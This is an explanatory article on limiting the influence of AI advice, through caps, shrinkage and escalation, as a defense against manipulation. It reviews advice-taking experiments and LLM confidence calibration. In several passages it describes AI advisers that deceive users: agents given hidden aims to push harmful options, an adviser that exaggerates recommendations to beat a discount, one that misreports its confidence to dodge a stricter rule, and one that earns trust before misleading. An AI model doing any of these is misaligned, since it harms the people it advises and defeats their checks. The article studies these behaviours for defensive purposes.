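# Discounting highly confident or unusual AI recommendations as a defense against manipulation

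## What does it mean to discount an AI recommendation?

Discounting an AI recommendation means letting it change a decision less than following it fully would. People and companies now ask AI systems what to buy, how to treat a patient and where to invest. Some of the advice is wrong, and some may serve interests other than the asker's. One proposed defense is to limit how far a single recommendation can move a decision, with a tighter limit when the advice is very confident or far from what anyone expected. The same limit also reduces the influence of good advice, including the surprising advice that would have been most valuable.

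Suppose a retailer's purchasing system orders 100 units of a product every week, and its AI adviser, stating 99% confidence, recommends 400 for next week. The system could order 400. It could move a quarter of the way toward the advice and order 175. If it had a rule that no recommendation may change an order by more than 20%, it would order 120. It could ignore the advice and order 100. Or it could hold the order and pass the recommendation to a human buyer, who might phone a few stores before choosing a number.

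| Response | Order | Shift | Weight of advice | Units short if demand is 400 | Units unsold if demand is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceptance | 400 | 300 | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| Shrinkage at one quarter | 175 | 75 | 0.25 | 225 | 75 |
| 20% cap | 120 | 20 | 0.07 | 280 | 20 |
| Rejection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Escalation | the buyer decides | depends on the check | depends on the check | depends on the check | depends on the check |

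The *baseline* is the decision the retailer would have made without the advice, here 100 units. The *shift* is the distance between the baseline and the decision made after the advice. The *weight of advice* is the shift divided by the distance between the baseline and the advice. It is 0 when the retailer ignores the advice and 1 when the retailer follows it fully. With the 20% cap, the weight is 20/300, or about 0.07.

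The last measure, weight of advice, comes from psychology. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students to date historical events, showed them another person's estimate and let them answer again. The students' mean weight was 0.27, close to the one-quarter row in the table. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets that use the same formula, and counted algorithms as possible advisers. People moved between 32% and 48% of the way toward the advice, depending on how good the description of the adviser made the advice sound.

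*Shrinkage* means moving a fixed fraction of the way toward the advice. A *cap* is a fixed upper limit on the shift. If b is the baseline and a is the advice, shrinkage at one quarter gives b + (a − b)/4. A cap of c units gives a when a lies within c of b, and otherwise moves c units from b toward a. With a baseline of 100 and a cap of 20, a recommendation of 110 becomes 102.5 under shrinkage and stays at 110 under the cap. A recommendation of 4,000 becomes 1,075 under shrinkage and 120 under the cap. Shrinkage therefore weakens even ordinary recommendations and sets no limit on the shift, while the cap changes only advice that goes beyond it. *Escalation*, as in the buyer's phone calls, means sending the recommendation for a further check instead of applying, shrinking or rejecting it. It takes time and attention, and it is the only response in the table that brings in new information.

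The retailer can easily choose the wrong baseline. Suppose it measures the 20% cap from last week's order, and the adviser recommends 20% more each week. The orders run 120, 144, 173 and so on, and pass 400 in the eighth week without ever breaching the cap. Last week's order already reflects earlier advice, so it no longer shows what the retailer would have ordered without the adviser.

The last two columns of the table correspond to two standards in computer science, consistency and robustness. *Consistency* is how well a procedure performs when the prediction is perfect, and *robustness* is how well it is guaranteed to perform however wrong the prediction is. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of procedures that use untrusted predictions, describes a "trust parameter", fixed in advance, that trades one against the other. Full acceptance has the best consistency in the table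 and the worst robustness, and rejection has the reverse.

If the retailer knew the probability p that the advice was right, it would often have no reason to order an amount in between. Suppose demand will be either 100 or 400, each unit short costs m in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs h. Every unit ordered beyond 100 then saves m with probability p and wastes h with probability 1 − p. If pm exceeds (1 − p)h, all 300 extra units are worth ordering and the retailer should order 400; if pm is smaller, none are and it should order 100. An order of 120 is never best. (Intermediate orders can be best when costs rise faster than quantity, for instance when 300 spare units would overflow the warehouse.) In this simple case, then, the reason for a cap has to be that the retailer does not know p and has only the adviser's own figure of 99%.

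### Confidence and unusualness

A limit can stay the same for all advice, or it can tighten when the advice looks suspicious. The triggers usually considered are confidence and unusualness, which work quite differently.

A retailer can have reason to tighten its limit when an AI adviser sounds sure, even though people ordinarily give a confident expert more weight. Giving that weight makes sense when the expert is well *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of cases in which the expert is right. But an AI adviser reports its own confidence, so it can claim 99% for any recommendation, and one trying to manipulate the order has every reason to do so. It can also report lower confidence to avoid the tighter limit. If the retailer halves its cap whenever stated confidence exceeds 95%, an adviser that has learned the rule can report 94% and recommend the same 400 units.

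The retailer can use its own records to calculate how far a recommendation is from the number it would expect. An adviser can avoid this trigger only by recommending something closer to that number, which limits how far it can shift the retailer's decision. Unusualness is therefore a more reliable trigger than high confidence, at least against an adviser that knows the rules.

Whether a recommendation is unusual depends on what it is compared with. One comparison is with the user's own estimate. Yaniv gives the example of a traveler who guesses that two places lie 10 miles apart. An adviser who says 15 miles prompts a small correction, while one who says 80 makes the traveler suspect that somebody is badly mistaken. Another comparison is with other advisers. If two separate forecasting tools propose 380 and 410 units, then 400 is far from the retailer's baseline but ordinary among advisers,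 though the agreement means little if all three run on the same underlying model. The retailer could also look at past decisions, and 400 looks less strange if it ordered 390 in the same week last December. If a rule is stricter with "unusual" advice but doesn't name its reference point, the same recommendation of 400 could count as unusual or ordinary.

People sometimes judge advice by its distance from their own first estimate, even when they could compare it with other advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes an earlier study in which people with several advisers tended to ignore the opinions farthest from their own first estimate and average the rest.

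A large gap between the advice and one's own estimate also doesn't show which of them is wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists experiments with conflicting results. People gave distant advice less weight in one, more in another, and about the same in a third. Suspicion of the adviser's motives may explain part of the disagreement. In an experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants dated events with help from two advisers that generated advice in exactly the same way. The experimenter described one as always doing its best and the other as sometimes trying to lead them astray. Participants mostly discounted advice that was far from their own estimate and came from the suspected adviser. With 17 participants this is only a hint, but the pattern is sensible, because a surprising number from a friend is a reason to think one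 has missed something.

### Honest error and manipulation

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like the one in the purchasing example. A standard inventory formula computed an order, and a language model could accept or override it after reading the sales history, the calendar date and a description of the product. The model sometimes mistook noise in the data for a change in demand. This is an honest error, in that nobody profits from it and the next false alarm may well be in the opposite direction.

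*Manipulation* is advice chosen to move the decision toward the adviser's aim and against the interest of the person advised. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four possible ingredients of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a Google model could change the beliefs and behavior of study participants. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, whether or not the person ends up worse off. The definition by aim and interest fits this subject better, because limiting how far advice can shift a decision can only reduce the damage to the decision and doesn't change the method of influence.

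An AI can manipulate people even if nobody intends harm. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, note that manipulation can result from a badly specified training objective. They imagine a fitness assistant, trained to keep users engaged, that holds back information about the risks of excessive exercise. A purchasing adviser trained to maximize units shipped could similarly favor large orders. Manipulation can also rely entirely on true statements, in which case checking the facts in a recommendation would miss it. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a traveler off a plane can mention recent crashes that really happened.

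A defense that works against error can fail against manipulation because a manipulator chooses when to mislead. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts ordinary faults with a hostile opponent, and compares designing for the opponent to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Suppose the retailer compares the adviser's last 50 recommendations with actual sales and finds 49 of them good. That is strong evidence about number 51 if the adviser is honest, but a manipulator could have supplied the same 49 good answers in order to be believed on the 51st.

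Shrinkage has a similar weakness. Bailey and colleagues write that averaging one's own estimate with someone else's usually improves accuracy if the estimates are independent and the advice is "well-intentioned". An adviser with bad intentions can exaggerate its recommendation to offset the discount. If the retailer's own estimate is 100 and it moves a quarter of the way toward the recommendation, an adviser that knows this and wants an order of 400 recommends 1,300. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies advisers who anticipate how a client will weigh their recommendation against the client's own view and a second opinion from an AI.

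Defenses against manipulation can also fail to prevent unintentional errors. Buying the adviser from a vendor with no stake in the size of the order removes one motive to manipulate but doesn't correct the adviser's mistakes. A 20-unit cap stops a sudden jump to 400, but an adviser that mistakenly overestimates demand by 15 units every week stays under the cap.

### The basic case for a cap, and against it

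A manipulator gains nothing unless it changes the decision. Under the 20% cap, it can add at most 20 units to this week's order, however clever its argument and whatever confidence it states. This limit holds even if the retailer never suspects manipulation.

The idea predates current AI advisers. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends limiting the weight of any line of argument that rests on great uncertainty. Under that limit, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another should get no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. The essay also describes a "regression to normality", in which stranger conclusions need stronger support. In the purchasing example, these would be a cap and a trigger for unusual recommendations.

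A cap may also weaken an adviser's motive to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power over people will probably have little incentive to change them, since it would gain nothing from the effort. This only holds if the adviser cannot raise the cap itself. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an adviser grows with the adviser's own messages. In that model, a cap imposed from outside limits what the person can lose, but it does not recover value the adviser has already diverted.

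However, a cap does not stop a manipulator who benefits from the baseline decision, because that manipulator has no need to change it. Suppose demand is about to reach 400 units, and the adviser serves a competitor who wants the store's shelves to be empty. The adviser recommends the baseline order of 100 units, and the cap does not apply because the recommendation leaves the order unchanged. A cap keeps the decision close to the baseline, which is useful only to the extent that the baseline is good.

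The basic case against a cap is that an adviser with new knowledge must also move the decision to be useful. Baek and colleagues' results show how much that movement can matter. They scored each method by its profit as a share of an optimistic ceiling, using 1,320 simulated product histories, 600 of them built from real clothing sales. With the model they report in most detail, letting the language model override the formula raised the average score from 0.445 to 0.538. The formula alone scored higher when demand was stable (0.802 against 0.771), but the override scored higher when demand trended upward (0.761 against 0.626). The gap was widest when a quarter of supplier orders never arrived, a possibility the formula did not account for (0.385 with the override, 0.154 without).

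So the adviser helped most where the baseline was worst, and in those situations a good recommendation may have to be far from the baseline. None of the four methods in the comparison capped the override, so these figures do not show how much of the gain a cap would have removed. Baek and colleagues summarize similar evidence from an older analysis of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small human adjustments to a computed forecast tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. A cap would limit the large adjustments but not the small ones. GiveWell's essay also acknowledges that the style of reasoning it would restrain generates surprising conclusions and new ideas.

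### Who applies the limit

People can discount advice without a written rule, as Yaniv's students did. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists proposed explanations, including that people anchor on their first estimate and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Neither explanation has much to do with manipulation. This kind of discounting is also open to argument, because the AI can make the case for an exception in the same conversation as the recommendation.

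Human judgment can still add a good deal. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, Baek and colleagues let people see the language model's order and its reasoning before they chose their own. These participants scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula without a human.

Software that acts on a model's output can apply the same cap every time, regardless of any argument in the recommendation, provided the model has no access to the cap's setting. Software can also escalate a recommendation to a person. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, has one AI agent draft purchase orders and pass them to a second agent to send to the supplier, while a human gets the same drafts to review and approve. In any such arrangement, a buyer who objects after the supplier has confirmed an order is too late to limit it.

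An institution can set rules that bind both the software and the staff. The retailer might require a second signature on any order above 200 units, whether the software or an employee proposed it. The buyer then cannot approve such an order alone, even if the adviser has completely convinced her.

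## How far can AI advice move people, and do they discount it unprompted?

An AI adviser can talk people into a choice that costs them money, even when they know that somebody may profit from it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, showed this with an investment choice that has a right answer. Participants received 100 units of income in each of six periods and first decided how much to invest each period (x). They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and took 3%. Before market returns, the first fund leaves (x − 2) × 0.91 units of each contribution and the second leaves (x − 6) × 0.97. Market returns multiply both figures equally, so the first fund is better if x is below about 67 and the second is better if x is above that.

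The researchers told a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, picked at random, but gave it no script or persuasion techniques. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The table shows how that share changed with an adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
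|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot moved people further than the amateurs did, in both directions. Its lead over the professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors had a professional adviser and the gap when both promoted the worse fund was too small to distinguish from chance. Even if a chatbot only roughly matches a professional, it can talk to millions of customers at once.

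The second row shows the disclosure test, in which the researchers told participants that someone playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund the participants chose. They didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so participants could not tell which way to correct. A general loss of trust should still have weakened the chatbot's influence in both directions, but that influence did not detectably change.

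Doing well without help was not much protection either. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% of those without advice chose correctly. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, fewer than half did. (Some of the 87.7% may have simply looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them.)

However, someone who invested all 100 units lost only about 2% of the fund's final value by choosing wrongly. Participants had fixed the amount before they met the chatbot adviser, so it could influence the fees they paid but not how much they invested. Fixing the amount first limited large investors' losses much as a cap would, while their own skepticism did little to reduce them.

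### Hidden aims and manipulative wording

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, explicitly gave two of three AI agents harmful aims. Their 233 participants considered hypothetical purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product they didn't need or a habit of blaming themselves. Participants rated the options, talked to one of the agents and rated the options again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

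In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful agent, 61.4% with the manipulative agent and 59.6% with the manipulative agent that also had tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. (The financial percentages in the paper's abstract differ slightly, but only the ones given here match its effect sizes.) Compared with the helpful agent, the manipulative agents had effect sizes between 0.64 and 0.68, measured by Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q for two proportions p and q. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

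The tactics did not make people switch more often, but they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants remarked unprompted on signs of an ulterior motive in the agent with tactics, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative agent. Large majorities still found both agents helpful.

Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in nine experiments with a much larger sample of 10,101 people. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and, in one version, also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, the model used those techniques in 30.3% of its responses when told to and in 8.8% when not. The two versions were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than static cards with arguments for the same side. A filter for manipulative language would therefore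 miss much of the influence.

Their results on other subjects varied more. In finance, both versions reversed more people's investment preferences than the cards did, and got more people to stake bonus money on the result. For health supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

### When AI advice barely moves people

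Some experiments find that AI advice has little or no effect on decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after an AI recommendation. Each extra point of distance between the first portfolio and the recommendation was associated with 0.925 of a point of distance at the end, so most of the gap remained.

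One plausible explanation is that people already know roughly how generous they want to be and how much risk they can stand, but few know offhand whether a 2-unit charge plus 9% is better than a 6-unit charge plus 3%. If so, AI advice most influences the decisions people find hardest to check, which are also the ones they most need advice on. These experiments don't establish this, because they differ in many other ways, including whether the adviser was trying to push people toward a particular answer.

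### Discounting before AI

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people give their own opinion more weight than another person's, even when that person is just as likely to be right. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this *egocentric discounting*. *Seeking advice*, a later paper on how people sample opinions, calls it the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments after advice.

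In the experiment that produced Yaniv's average weight of 0.27, participants discounted advice but still got most of its benefit. Thirty students answered 15 history questions, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and each piece of advice came from another student chosen at random. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so a weight near one half would have made sense, but 28 of the 30 gave less than that on average. Even so, the advice reduced average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight, which would have raised the average to the best value in hindsight, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%.

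People appear to discount AI advice too. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. When participants saw forecasts from both a company's AI and a personal AI, the best-fitting weights were 0.37 for the company's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast, so the two AIs together had nearly two-thirds of the weight. Even if people discount each adviser separately, several advisers can together dominate a decision, which is a problem if one company controls them all.

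### Far advice gets less weight but moves people further

In a second experiment, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from each person's first answer. For each of 24 questions, a computer searched 120 answers from earlier participants and picked one that was near the person's own, at a medium distance or far away. Yaniv split the 48 students into halves by how accurate their first answers were. The last two rows below show the average weight times the average distance, a rough estimate of how far answers shifted.

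| | Near advice | Middling advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from first answer | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
| Weight, more knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Weight, less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Rough shift, more knowledgeable half | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Rough shift, less knowledgeable half | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

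The more knowledgeable students gave far advice about half the weight they gave near advice, but it still moved their estimates by about twice as many years. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear discount for distance, perhaps because they thought even a distant answer might be better than their own.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* covers the range between these three points. In its first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. A computer then invented advice 5% to 75% above or below each estimate and attributed it to a highly ranked earlier participant. Students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. The average weight they gave the advice rose steeply as it moved away from their estimate, then slowly fell. The amount by which they changed their estimates grew almost linearly over the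 whole range. A second experiment, on the calories in food, found the same pattern.

Without prompting, people therefore discount advice more by moving only part of the way toward it than by capping how far they move, so exaggerated advice usually moves them further. They may well stop listening when advice is far enough from their own estimate, but a recommendation 75% away was not far enough to show this.

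Even when students ignored advice close to their own estimates, it made them more confident in those estimates. That could help an adviser that benefits from the baseline decision, since endorsing the retailer's usual order would leave the buyer less inclined to check it.

### Confident advice gets more weight

People give less weight to distant advice but more weight to confident advice. They tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. The tendency is strongest when they have no clear information about accuracy, and it weakens once they can see the speaker's mistakes. Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that calibration mattered more than confidence to how credible people found a witness. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single investment may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and until then has to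 judge it mainly by its tone.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how an AI's stated confidence affects people's answers. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. Its confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the other five.

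Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the AI's confidence label was a good guide and by 2 points where it was misleading. Among participants who started out right and received wrong advice, the ratio of ending up wrong to staying right was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence. Participants were also more likely to reject correct advice when the AI expressed low confidence. Among those who started out wrong, the ratio of staying wrong to accepting the correction was 5.96 with low confidence and 0.53 with high. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these gaps, but the gaps are large.

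### Why exaggerated confidence once helped

An earlier experiment at Stanford seems to support the opposite conclusion. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's position on the same scale, and could then adjust their own. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier human participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was inflated.

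People changed their response only about half the time. In the painting task, their accuracy rose from 63.7% to 75.5% with advice that was right 90.1% of the time, less than half of the available improvement. The researchers fitted a model of when people revise their answers and used it to choose a formula for inflating the AI's confidence. The formula turned 70% into 80%, for instance, but didn't change which answer the AI recommended. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that with new participants, the inflated confidence raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points more than the original confidence did. A repeat with 100 people in Britain gave an average gain of 5.2 points.

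The exaggeration worked because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it, and they were underusing it. Suppose the adviser answers 90 of 100 two-option painting questions correctly and the user answers 64 correctly. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the adviser is right in 26 more of the disagreements than the user. Anything that makes the user follow the adviser more often, evenly across the disagreements, will therefore correct more mistakes than it causes. If the adviser were less accurate than the user, the same exaggeration would do harm.

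Fregosi and colleagues' AI was also better than its users, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. But their misleading labels did something that the Stanford formula could not do. The formula raised confidence while preserving its order, so that advice the AI had been surer of still looked surer. The misleading labels reversed the order, with high confidence on wrong answers and low confidence on right ones. That is much closer to what a manipulator would choose. People can apparently do well with an adviser that is too sure of everything, provided it is good and is surest when it is right. (Whether current AI models meet that condition is a separate question.)

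Vodrahalli and colleagues warned that the method was not ready for practical use, partly because it can mislead users. They did not test experts such as clinicians or check whether people would learn over time to distrust an adviser that always sounds sure.

### Do people discount the right advice?

*Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is*, a theoretical paper, shows that people can be rational to give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. This holds when they know their own competence better than the adviser's, because a very surprising answer is partly evidence that the adviser is incompetent. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a broader defense of egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice. People in laboratory experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but they bring habits from a world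 in which too much trust can do serious harm.

But people are not very good at telling helpful distant advice from misleading distant advice. In his third experiment, Yaniv created advice by shifting each of 76 students' first answers up or down by some number of years, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. When the advice was far from their own answer, the more knowledgeable students gave it a weight of 0.27 if it was helpful and 0.18 if it was misleading. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still discounted the helpful advice heavily. The less knowledgeable students gave distant advice a weight of 0.29 if it was helpful and 0.34 if it was misleading.

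Many people already discount unusual recommendations, so a rule limiting the influence of such recommendations would extend that habit and add a cap on how far one can move them. Limiting the influence of confident recommendations would go against people's instincts. It would also make them less accurate when the adviser is good, since the Stanford participants lost accuracy by trusting the AI too little.

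Confidence and distance from a person's own view have opposing effects on how far advice moves them, and the Stanford data suggest that the effect of confidence is stronger. Vodrahalli and colleagues' model predicted that people would be most likely to revise their response when the advice was confident and wrong. Most first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted what the person had just said. The revisions were also largest when confident advice contradicted the first answer. A defense against manipulation needs people to move less in that situation, but at least in these tasks they moved more.

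## How much is an AI model's stated confidence worth?

People follow confident advice more readily, which helps them only if the adviser is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Whether AI models meet that condition depends on two properties of their stated confidence, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ranking is whether the model states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

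Suppose an AI purchasing adviser makes 100 recommendations to a retailer, and 70 turn out to be right. If it states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer tell good recommendations from bad ones. Now suppose it states 99% for each of the 70 right recommendations and 98% for each of the 30 wrong ones. It is overconfident by almost 29 percentage points, but a retailer who noticed the pattern could avoid all the wrong recommendations by following only those rated 99%.

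The standard measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and find the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for the adviser that always states 70% and 0.287 for the one that states 99% or 98%. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so studies often report overconfidence as well.

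The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The adviser that always states 70% scores 0.5, and the one that states 99% when right and 98% when wrong scores 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses a constant stated confidence to show that perfect calibration doesn't guarantee any ranking ability.

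Many studies also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score combines both properties, so a bad score doesn't show which one is poor. The constant adviser scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.29, so the constant adviser does better even though its confidence is useless for choosing between recommendations.

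### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading passages and logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. But they were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions and overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they averaged 58.6% correct. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the *hard-easy effect*.

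Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. The models stated 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real figure was 92.0%, and 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real figure was 9.6%.

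Between the easiest and hardest versions of the question, the chance of being right fell by 82 points, but the models' stated confidence fell by only 46. A fixed discount cannot correct this. Subtracting 9 points from every stated confidence level, to match the models' average overconfidence, would make confidence in the one-year answers slightly more accurate but leave the 20-year answers underconfident by more than 20 points.

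The five reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions than the six chat models. Their mean confidence was 53.5% and their mean score was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models still showed the hard-easy effect, but more weakly.

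The effect is a problem for anyone who relies on AI advice, because people tend to ask about things they find hard. If those things are also hard for the model, its confidence is likely to be most inflated on those questions.

### A mathematician's shortlist

Open research problems are an extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to resolve them. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty.

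On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved 9 (10.3%), each with a computer-checked proof. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem.

The ranking was much better, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems to which the model gave at least a 75% chance, it solved 4, or 24%. Of the other 70, it solved 5, or 7%. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done better to choose the ones the model rated highest, but should still have expected most of them to go unsolved.

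The gap was probably wider because the model chose the problems itself, so the list favored those whose difficulty it had underestimated. It was probably also wider because the model was forecasting work it had not yet done, rather than rating its confidence in a finished answer. Both can also happen with business advice, such as when an AI adviser picks the new product it thinks will sell best.

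### Signs of improvement

On more ordinary questions, the best models now do about as well as a careful person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

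Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 76% of the questions. If it had stated 76% every time, it would have scored about 0.18, so most of its advantage came from being surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. The test may have made that easier than usual. A quarter of the questions asked for facts no model could be expected to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, while others were calculations that most models got right. A model can separate those two groups without being able to tell which of its calculations are wrong.

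Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic's Opus models improved over three releases, from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, had the worst score, 0.367.

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a photograph or AI-generated. The match between the models' confidence and accuracy changed rapidly within a month. Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The worst was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose mean confidence was 87.5% but whose accuracy was 58.3%. Five models released in July ranged from 5.7 points underconfident to 3.3 points overconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.1 points.

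Stated confidence also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and another July model reached 12.4 points, while most of the June models were within 2 points of zero. But GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 93% of the time, so the task was fairly easy for it. A model with the same accuracy that stated 93% for every portrait would have had an equally small gap between average confidence and accuracy.

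### When confidence carries no signal

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows that a model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence in individual answers is almost useless for telling which are correct. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 answered an exam question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer. The task was deliberately misleading, because the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. When the models saw only the answers and the possible writers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and stated 64% confidence on average. But across four versions of the task, the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was practically zero, at −0.015.

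DeepSeek V4 also showed no correlation, and it stated 88% confidence but was right 23% of the time. Three other models were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. The study used three short texts on one topic, so it cannot show how common this is. But it does show that current models can be well calibrated on average even when their confidence doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right.

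GPT-5.6 Sol or its Ultra version appears in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Task | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Was confidence higher when the model was right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI portraits | 93% | 93% | Yes, by 8.5 points |
| Matching exam answers to writers | 64% | 63% | No |
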